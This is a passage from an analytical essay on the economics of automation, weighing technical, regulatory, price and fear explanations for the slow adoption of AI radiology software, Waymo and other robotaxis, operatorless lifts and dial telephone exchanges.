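Some of the reasons are technical. Software often does worse in a new hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, and one radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Developers often don't test for this problem. Among the models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Each buyer therefore has to check the software on its own scans before trusting it. This adds a fixed cost that large hospitals can bear more easily than small ones, just as large farms could more easily bear the cost of a reaper in David's study.

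Most tools look for only one finding. A model might search a chest scan for lung nodules but not for broken ribs. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of the scans American radiologists read. Running many models at once doesn't solve this, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs ten tools on each scan and each tool wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient sets off at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

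A radiologist has to check every one of those alarms. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down for this reason. He also argues that greater accuracy alone doesn't justify replacing the doctor with a machine. In his example in Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, but the radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the software misses. The record of CAD suggests that this benefit isn't guaranteed, since doctors may also stop looking where the software flags nothing.

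The limit to one finding may not last, because newer models can process a whole image and draft the report. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two such products for chest X-rays, from Cognita and Aidoc. The FDA gave both a status that speeds up its review, but as of June 2026 it had not authorised any tool of this kind, and hospitals could use them only in research studies. A draft can contain thousands of possible findings, and Cognita's chief executive says testing each one would be infeasible. Cognita expects a radiologist to review and edit the drafts.

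The FDA's rules are an institutional barrier to replacing radiologists. Software that assists a physician, who still reads the scan and signs the report, has to perform only as well as tools already on the market. Software that works alone must also reliably reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products to have met this standard. Clinics may use it only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the photograph.

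The technical reason for the rule is that a hidden defect in software that no doctor checks could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. But the profession has also defended the rule. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America urged the FDA to hold off on creating a route for autonomous software in radiology. They argued that nobody had good criteria for showing that such software works across hospitals, and the evidence on new hospitals supports them. Both groups also represent radiologists, whose work the software would do.

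Software makers have met resistance even for assistive tools. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. The agency suggested instead that makers agree planned changes with it in advance, so that they don't need a new review for every update. Twelve of the AI devices it authorised in the second quarter of 2026 referred to such a plan.

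Malpractice insurance is another barrier, and it would remain even if the FDA changed its rules. Diagnostic mistakes account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one broken program could harm many patients at once. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports without coverage. Clinics can still use software without a physician's review if someone else takes on the risk. The maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages from its software's mistakes if they follow the FDA's conditions, though this presumably raises what clinics pay.

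Billing rules also affect adoption through cost. American insurers pay a physician's fee for interpreting a scan. A hospital that let software interpret scans alone would save part of a radiologist's salary but would probably lose the fee that covered it, unless insurers agreed to an exception. In a hospital that bills for each scan, the apparent $35 advantage could easily disappear.

### The rest of the job

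Reading scans is also only part of what radiologists do. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and checking which scans doctors had ordered. Reading software does none of this other work, so this limit on replacement is mainly technical, and it cuts the possible saving from $35 a scan to less than $13. The study may understate the risk for radiologists who work from home. Many more now do, and they often do little but read scans. Hinton has since said that he based his view of the profession on a former student whose job consisted only of interpreting scans.

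Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Interpreting scans takes 36% of radiologists' working week, so software that halved the interpretation time would cut their total hours per scan by 18%. A 22% rise in the number of scans would cancel that saving if their other work grew in proportion.

Something similar happened in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, the change raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. In the United States, digital images cut the median wait for an X-ray report from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments. Doctors could then use scans for decisions that couldn't wait three days. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, though faster scanners and other changes must account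 for some of the increase. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Bessen's bank tellers similarly kept their jobs when cheaper branches led banks to open more of them.

### A Swedish trial

Software has the best chance of reading scans without a radiologist in breast screening, because mammograms use a few standard views and the software needs to look for only one disease. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram separately, which doubles the labour even though the great majority of women screened have no cancer.

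In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the software's marks to help them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a trial of AI in mammography screening. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, although that difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, AI had cut reading work by 44%, according to ecancer (January 2026).

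This trial is much better evidence than radiologists ever had for CAD, and it shows that the software saved labour. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 of the 100 women had one reading instead of two. Most American clinics already use one reader, so the same software could save them reading time only if it made each reading quicker or read some mammograms with no radiologist.

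A Norwegian study, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), suggests what might happen in the second case. It tested commercial software on 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software rated as high risk, they would have had about 70% less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. Because the study used past examinations, it doesn't show how radiologists would have behaved if they had read only high-risk cases.

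### The Katz dispute

Mitchell Katz is a doctor who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He wants AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace...*). "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He expected "major savings" and wider access to screening, and asked the other hospital chiefs there why they shouldn't press New York State to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

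David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the panel that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Most women who attend screening don't have cancer, so even a poor test's negative results would usually be right. For comparison, in the American records behind the 2015 CAD study, radiologists who read without CAD missed a cancer in about 7 of every 10,000 mammograms they judged normal. Those records include high-risk women, who are more likely to have cancer, so the two figures suggest that the AI is about as good as a radiologist and perhaps better. Lubarsky has since complained that people misrepresented him and said that he meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by a company that sells software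 to radiologists.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was "deeply disappointed" and asked him for an explanation, though it welcomed technology that would "strengthen, not replace" doctors' judgement. In a column, the new chair of the American College of Radiology dismissed "certain external CEO statements" and argued that demand for scans was at a new high.

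Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argued that replacing radiologists would save too little to fix the system's finances. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from the American Roentgen Ray Society's April meeting, pay for radiology staff takes less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million a year. The system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years, so replacing every radiologist with free software would close less than 8% of the gap. These figures are a good argument against expecting AI to fix a public hospital's finances, but they don't show that Katz's plan isn't financially worthwhile, since a hospital may want to save $10 million even if that won't close its deficit.

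Suhail's claim is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian results, at least for low-risk mammograms. Katz spoke of replacing "a great deal of radiologists", but the good evidence is about mammograms, which are a small part of their work. For most other scans, software still covers too few findings to read them without a radiologist, and changing the law wouldn't alter that.

Regulation is probably the main obstacle to the narrower plan, though New York's rules are only part of it. Federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, the FDA would have to authorise software to read them alone, and the hospitals would still need insurance. Brunner doubted that plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators and lobbying groups were "just going to roll over".

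The argument over replacing radiologists may also affect how many there are. The American College's chair denies that trainees are abandoning the field but concedes that the applicant pool has shrunk in recent years. If forecasts like Hinton's are putting students off, the shortage will grow, and so will radiologists' pay and the savings Katz could promise.

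## Was it fear, price or the technology that held back driverless cars?

In 2016, the year Hinton told hospitals to stop training radiologists, Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Its chief executive, Mark Fields, said ride-hailing services would be using it by 2021. Taxis looked easier to automate than hospitals because drivers' pay accounts for a large part of the price of a ride, and drivers lack the power that radiologists get from signing reports.

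In 2021 Waymo was the only American company selling rides to the public in cars with nobody at the wheel, and it sold them only in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still controls it.

### Forecasts based on the driver's pay

In 2014 Travis Kalanick, who then ran Uber, gave the usual reason for expecting driverless taxis, or robotaxis. A ride was expensive, he said, because "you're paying for the other dude in the car". The car maker GM told investors in 2017 that ride-hailing cost over $2.50 a mile and that driverless cars would bring this below $1 by 2025. RethinkX, a think tank, calculated the same year that rides in shared driverless electric cars would cost a quarter to a tenth as much as driving a new car of one's own. In 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that a robotaxi would cost less than 18 cents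 a mile to run.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was one of the few people to publish a forecast for driverless cars, with dates, that proved too pessimistic. He thought the technology would need much longer to cope with real streets.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas drive themselves completely | about 2017 | Tesla's robotaxis started in 2025 with an employee in the car |
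| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in high volume | 2021 | Ford gave up its driverless car venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are driverless | 2021 | Almost none were |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Driverless fleets carry 95% of American passenger miles | 2030 | Not yet due, but far out of reach |
| GM, 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
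| Brooks, 2018 | A robotaxi service that goes wherever riders choose within its area | 2032 at the earliest | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | about 2022 | 500,000 rides a week in March 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |

The optimists were wrong by at least three years, and their forecasts of the number of cars were usually off by much more. Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five years later than it once expected. The RethinkX forecast looks worst. JPMorgan's analysts expect Waymo to have 7% of the American ride-share market in 2030, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and ride-sharing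 is a small part of all driving.

The public was optimistic too. In a survey reported by Insurance Journal (2019), 55% of people thought that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, although only 19% would have been comfortable putting family members in a self-driving car.

These missed forecasts are weak evidence against the cost argument. The forecasters calculated how much a working driverless car would save, and their figures may still prove roughly right. Their mistake was to assume that engineers could build one within a few years.

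### A car that could not yet do the job

Arizona's experience helps separate the technology from fear and price as explanations. In 2015 its governor invited companies to test driverless cars there, with few conditions. Waymo began selling rides in the Phoenix suburbs in 2018, with an employee at the wheel, and offered the public driverless rides from October 2020. Some residents threw rocks at the cars or slashed their tyres, but they had no way to keep the cars out. Even with a friendly government and a very rich parent company, Waymo needed five years to offer the public driverless rides in a small suburban area with wide roads and little rain.

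Most driving is easy, and the difficulty lies in rare events that a test car may not meet for months. Proving that a car is safe enough is slow for the same reason. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far a company would have to drive to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company needs that chance to be 5%, so:

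n = ln(20) / λ

Human drivers in the US have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. Oh reports that Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence on them comes sooner. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles, though this is the company's own comparison.

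Unreliable software also uses up the saving on drivers. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's remote staff had to step in every 2.5 to 5 miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state data showing that Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The two companies may count interventions differently, but the gap is large.

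Driverless trucks are a useful comparison because they carry no passengers who might be afraid to ride. The possible saving is also large, since a driver's pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck. Federal law also limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, while a driverless truck could keep going. Texas has allowed vehicles without drivers since 2017. Yet Aurora, the leading American company, missed its target of launching by the end of 2023 and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston only in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, and at the end of 2025 it still had only a handful of driverless trucks. Neither fear nor law explains that delay in Texas, and the possible saving would lead us to expect a faster rollout.

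### From 50,000 rides a week to 500,000

Once Waymo's cars worked in big cities, the service grew quickly.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

Waymo's rides doubled about every five months in the first eleven months, then took another eleven months to double again. The company went from three cities at the start of 2025 to ten in March 2026 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, after tens of thousands of people signed up there (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it had 15.

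The figures in this record for May 2024, April 2025 and March 2026 are equally spaced in time, so exactly one logistic curve passes through them. Its ceiling is K = 583,000 rides a week, which implies that Waymo had nearly finished growing by the spring of 2026. That result is strange, because in a single week that October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo's growth depends on how many cars it can buy and which cities it can enter, so a slow year is weak evidence about the ceiling.

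Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February 2026 that she expected a million rides a week by the end of the year. California's newest figures make that unlikely. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record, but only 8% above its April peak. If California stayed near that level, the other states would have to supply about 640,000 a week, and in the spring they probably supplied fewer than 200,000. Growth slowed partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Rides in July and August averaged about 288,000 a week, 9% below June, and jumped after the cars returned to the freeways.

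Chinese services have grown at a similar pace with much lower fares. Baidu, the search company, reported that its Apollo Go robotaxis reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo did. In Wuhan, its largest market, rides started at 4 yuan in 2024, while human drivers charged at least 18 yuan for a similar trip. Taxi drivers there complained that the cars were taking away their livelihoods, but the city government supported the service and it kept expanding.

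### Two in three afraid

AAA, the American motoring association, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The results below come from Fortune (2017), Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Teslarati, and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The ridership figures are Waymo's and cover the first half of each year.

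| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Waymo's driverless rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | none for the public |
| December 2017 | 63% | none for the public |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | none for the public |
| 2019 | 71% | none for the public |
| 2021 | 54% | very few |
| 2022 | 55% | very few |
| 2023 | 68% | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 66% | 50,000 |
| 2025 | 61% | 200,000 |

Fear was a poor predictor of ridership. It was lowest when almost nobody could buy a ride, and it rose by 13 points just before ridership began to grow quickly. In 2025 it was almost the same as at the end of 2017.

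News seems to affect these answers more than robotaxi rides do. The share of drivers who were afraid rose by ten points after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. But it fell slightly between the surveys before and after the worst robotaxi accident so far, which involved Cruise in San Francisco in October 2023.

Most people's fear of driverless cars could not have held back a service as small as Waymo's. If its half a million weekly rides come from people who take two each, Waymo has only 250,000 regular customers. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that 13% of American drivers said in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, which is about 30 million people. Even if only a fifth of them live near a robotaxi, Waymo has 6 million willing customers. Fear would limit ridership only once Waymo had run out of willing customers, so it could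 lower the ceiling K without affecting early growth.

Willingness may also grow with exposure. Most people know driverless cars only from the news, which reports crashes and ignores uneventful trips, so a first ride makes the cars seem less alarming. Michigan Public (2019) reports an AAA finding that drivers who had used features such as lane departure warning were 70% more likely to be willing to ride in a fully self-driving car. But people who buy cars with such features probably like new technology anyway, so the finding can't show whether using the features made them more willing.

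San Francisco gives slightly better evidence because it shows change within one city. GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44% of voters supported robotaxis in 2023 and 67% in 2025. Between those polls, Waymo opened its service to everyone. Cruise also left, which may have improved the reputation of the remaining cars.

Obi (2026) reports that the share of people comfortable with driverless cars rose from 35% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. That 28-point rise is almost twice the largest change in AAA's series, but some of it may come from differences between the two groups of people who answered. Obi surveyed 2,002 people, all in states where at least one robotaxi service operates. It makes an app that compares the prices of Uber, Lyft and robotaxis, so it gains when riders have more services to choose from.

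Other surveys give lower numbers:

- UT Austin researchers asked 8,567 people, and only 24.7% felt comfortable about riding alone in a driverless car.
- AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) used yearly samples designed to represent the country and counted only drivers who knew something about automation. Their comfort with robotaxis fell over the six years, while their comfort with driverless trains rose.
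- In Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars are a common sight, most of 1,280 residents surveyed in spring 2026 doubted that robotaxis were safe, and only 5% had used one recently, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

These results fit the idea that attitudes follow exposure only if exposure means riding in the cars rather than seeing them go past. Few Americans had ridden in one as of February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to offer free rides to a random group of people and ask them the same questions before and after.

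### Dearer than Uber

Waymo grew while charging more than Uber and Lyft. In spring 2025, Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost 31% more than one with Uber and 41% more than one with Lyft. It repeated the study between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026, using nearly 95,000 rides. *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*, published by Axios, gives the new averages as $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. The gaps had narrowed to 13% and 27% because Waymo had lowered its prices and the other two had raised theirs. A $2.22 tip to the Uber driver would have made the average Uber ride cost as much as the average Waymo ride.

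Tesla charged far less, at $8.17 a ride, but stayed small. It had about 156 cars in the area, against roughly 1,000 for Waymo, so its customers waited longer. Each car still carried an employee to monitor it, because Tesla had no permit to run a driverless service in California. Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Since Tesla still had to pay someone in each car, its low price can't reflect a cost advantage from automation.

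These prices show that neither company needed a lower fare. Waymo had more would-be riders than cars at busy times, so it had little reason to cut its fares. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that in June 2026 the company began selling those riders a way to skip the queue. Some people were paying extra to ride without a driver, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear was holding the service back. Obi's study suggests that part of the attraction was novelty, which will wear off.

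Price may matter more from now on, because companies with idle cars usually cut their fares. In California, rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, which was weak over the summer, though the cars may also have been exploring new areas or been poorly distributed while the freeways were closed to them.

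### What a ride costs to provide

How much a robotaxi saves depends on how busy the car is. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in 2021 that one of its fully equipped cars cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. If that means $150,000, the capital charge over five years at 5% interest is about $95 a day. Suppose the depot, including rent and the staff who clean and charge the cars, costs another $60 a day for each car.

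The other costs depend on the number of rides. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 8.2 miles for every ride they gave, including the empty miles. At an assumed 30 cents a mile for electricity, repairs and insurance, that is $2.45. Remote staff helped a car about four times in every 100 rides. If each case takes five minutes of a person paid $30 an hour, the cost is 10 cents a ride, though the real figure must be higher because some staff have to sit waiting for calls. For a car that gives n rides a day:

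cost per ride = $155 / n + $2.55

| Cost per ride | 24 rides a day | 12 rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $3.96 | $7.92 |
| Depot, cleaning and charging | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Electricity, repairs and insurance | $2.45 | $2.45 |
| Remote staff | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $9.01 | $15.47 |

If a human driver in an ordinary car can give the same ride for $13.50 ($10 for half an hour's work and $3.50 for the car), the robotaxi matches that cost at about 14 rides a day. If the robotaxi cost $75,000, it would match it at about ten. This is the same kind of threshold as David's for the reaper, with rides per car in place of acres per farm. Waymo gives half a million rides a week with a little over 3,000 cars, which is at most 24 rides per car per day, so it is probably past the threshold in its busier cities. Pony.ai, a Chinese rival, reported in late 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou covered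 their own costs at 23 rides a day.

The example leaves out the engineers, who are the largest expense. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, and much of it presumably comes from developing the software and opening new cities. But at the example's gain of $4.50 a ride, covering a loss of that size would take another 35 million rides a week, seventy times what Waymo was giving in March.

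Waymo as a whole is far from paying for itself, but it is spreading because investors expect it to one day. They put in $16 billion in February, and lenders added $5 billion in October. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo wants to double its fleet from 4,000 to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Expected savings are driving the spread here, rather than savings a buyer can calculate today.

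Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh doubt that the expected savings will be enough to give companies that own driverless fleets an advantage over ride-hailing platforms. In their analysis, described in Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), the platform usually does better unless the robotaxi's cost savings are very large. A platform such as Uber can put more cars on the street within hours by giving drivers a bigger share of the fare, and it loses little if demand falls. A robotaxi company has to buy the cars first and keeps paying for them when they sit empty. When a robotaxi company enters a city, both sides cut fares, more people take rides, and passengers wait longer.

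California's empty miles are an example of the problem the analysis describes. In its worked example, a fall from 24 rides a day to 12 adds more than $6 to the cost of each ride, and Uber has no equivalent cost. But the analysis is a theory of who profits, and it doesn't predict when driverless cars will spread. The two business models can also combine, as when Uber's app offered Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

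### Permission

Cruise is the main case of regulators stopping a service that was already running. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about them. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

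GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Tunca also mentions technical and regulatory trouble. Waymo was operating in the same city, with the same residents and regulators, and kept its permits. The suspension therefore punished one company's conduct and wasn't a rejection of driverless cars. It may have helped Waymo by removing its main rival, and the episode fits Grubler's point that opposition can eliminate the weaker versions of a technology.

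Local officials in San Francisco wanted to limit Cruise and Waymo, and the fire department complained that their cars blocked its engines. In August 2023 a state commission nevertheless allowed both companies to charge for rides at any hour, and the city could not overrule it. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and other parts of the state.

Waymo's choice of cities fits this pattern. New York is the country's largest taxi market, with high fares and high pay for drivers, so it would come first if cost decided where Waymo opened. By March 2026 Waymo was instead in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, all in states where the law prevents cities from deciding whether to allow driverless cars. Snow might explain some of this, since Atlanta gets little and the other nine rarely get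 any. But Waymo opened in snowy Denver in September, and Colorado also bars cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

New York's traffic law, written for human drivers, requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, which in effect bans driverless cars. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited number of robotaxis in the state but not in New York City, where taxi drivers' organisations are strongest. Drivers' groups opposed even that, and she dropped the proposal the next month for lack of support in the legislature. The groups could therefore help keep the cars out by opposing a change to the law, without having to win a new ban.

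In Boston the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed a proposal by city councillors in 2025 to require a human safety specialist in every robotaxi. Such a rule would be easier to defend than the outright bans unions have won in other industries, and it would have much the same effect. If the specialist costs as much as a driver, the ride in the worked example rises from $9 to $19, and the robotaxi costs more than the car it was meant to replace. Like Rhode Island's checkout law, the proposal would work through the employer's costs, although it stems from workers' opposition.

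Federal regulators have been less of an obstacle. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December the company recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars, but it fixed them with an update and they kept carrying passengers. Federal rules restrict cars with no steering wheel more, like the one Ford promised. Their makers need an exemption from safety standards written for human drivers, which covers at most 2,500 cars a year for each manufacturer.

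Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people are delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year because most people think they drive better than average. But passengers' fear has not visibly slowed Waymo where it is allowed to operate. The argument is more plausible for voters, because a legislature can more easily side with the drivers when voters are wary.

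Britain will be a better test of passengers' fear than New York, because Parliament passed a law in 2024 that permits driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about them. Waymo intends to open in London. If fear limits ridership, its cars there should fill more slowly than they did in San Francisco at similar fares and waiting times.

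## When has refusal stopped or delayed a machine that would have paid?

New York's taxi drivers have kept driverless cars out so far, but the cars are too new to show whether such a refusal can last. Older machines are a better test, though those that people refused outright are easy to overlook because collections of adoption curves like Greene and colleagues' leave them out.

Slow spread alone doesn't prove refusal, so each case needs evidence that the machine would have been profitable at the time, ideally from a similar buyer elsewhere who was already making money with it. The case must also include a group that objected and had some way to stop the buyer.

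### Lifts without operators

Lift operators once drove the car and worked the doors. Inventors were filing patents for push-button lifts by 1887, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray's series in Elevator World. In WFDD's radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Gray describes passengers in about 1900 who stepped into a driverless lift, looked around and "walked right back out" to find the operator. According to the report, fear held back driverless lifts until New York's operators went on strike in 1945. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, Gizmodo reports.

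But the early push-button lift could not handle the traffic in a tall building. It answered one call at a time, which suited the private houses and small apartment buildings where, Elevator World reports, owners first used it. If each trip took a minute and callers rode alone, the car would carry 60 people an hour. A car whose operator collected 12 people on each round trip of two and a half minutes would carry 288, so an office tower would need nearly five push-button lifts to replace each operated one.

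Gray reports that Otis, the lift maker, finished an automatic system for controlling lift traffic in early 1925 and began advertising it the next year. In a patent that he applied for in May 1953, the inventor Charles Lerch described automatic and semi-automatic lifts as "rapidly increasing in popularity", as quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. Refusal can therefore have delayed operatorless lifts in busy buildings by about 25 years at most. Some of that delay had other causes. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that operators stayed on after partial automation both because they still did essential work and because they reassured passengers. Few office buildings went up during the Depression and the Second World War, and an owner with a working lift had good reason to keep it.

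The strike probably encouraged owners to install automatic lifts more than it deterred them, since it showed them how much they depended on operators. In 1953 a union leader who represented 4,000 operators and starters told tenants that automatic lifts wouldn't lower their rents and that operators prevented robberies and assaults, according to a newspaper clipping in the Pessimists Archive. He would hardly have needed to appeal to tenants if a law or a contract had kept the machines out. Without a count of lifts, though, we can't tell how much faster owners switched after 1945.

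### The telephone exchange

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to connect calls automatically. AT&T, the company that ran most American telephones, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual one, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points takes 38 years to go from 10% to 90%, close to the 37-year median that Greene and colleagues found for complex technologies.

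Customers complained about having to dial their own calls, local managers doubted that the machines were reliable, and newspapers reported the lost jobs. Congress eventually held hearings at which the operators' union confronted AT&T's executives. But Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute most of the delay to how the company worked and to the size of its local markets.

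AT&T had little reason to buy automatic switches for the first 28 years. Its early trials found no material savings, and it did not advise its local companies to install them in large cities until 1917, when its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators there. Some small independent companies had adopted Strowger's machine earlier, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night, so the machine could evidently pay for some buyers before it paid for AT&T.

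AT&T had built its business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Dial service needed new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings. It also needed a new kind of telephone number, because callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and a dial had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name.

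Feigenbaum and Gross show with a simple model why such links can make a good machine unprofitable. Automating a task lowers the cost of an activity that depends on it by α/2. Doing two linked tasks the same way, both by hand or both by machine, saves β. The cost of one activity, before the price of the machines, is then:

- everything by hand: 1 − β
- only the switching automated: 1 − α/2
- everything automated: 1 − α − β

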